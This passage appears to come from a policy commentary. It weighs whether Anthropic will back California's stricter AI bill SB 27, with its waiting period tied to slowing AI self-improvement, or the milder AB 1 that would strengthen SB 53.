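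Anthropic's response to SB 27 may soon show more about whether Amodei changed his strategy or his beliefs. On the same day that bill was published, California's legislators also published a milder one, AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and has the Assembly's speaker as a co-author. Anthropic might put all its effort into AB 1 for strategic reasons, since it looks much more likely to pass. But if Amodei believes what he wrote in November about slowing self-improvement, the company should also fight for the waiting period in SB 27.
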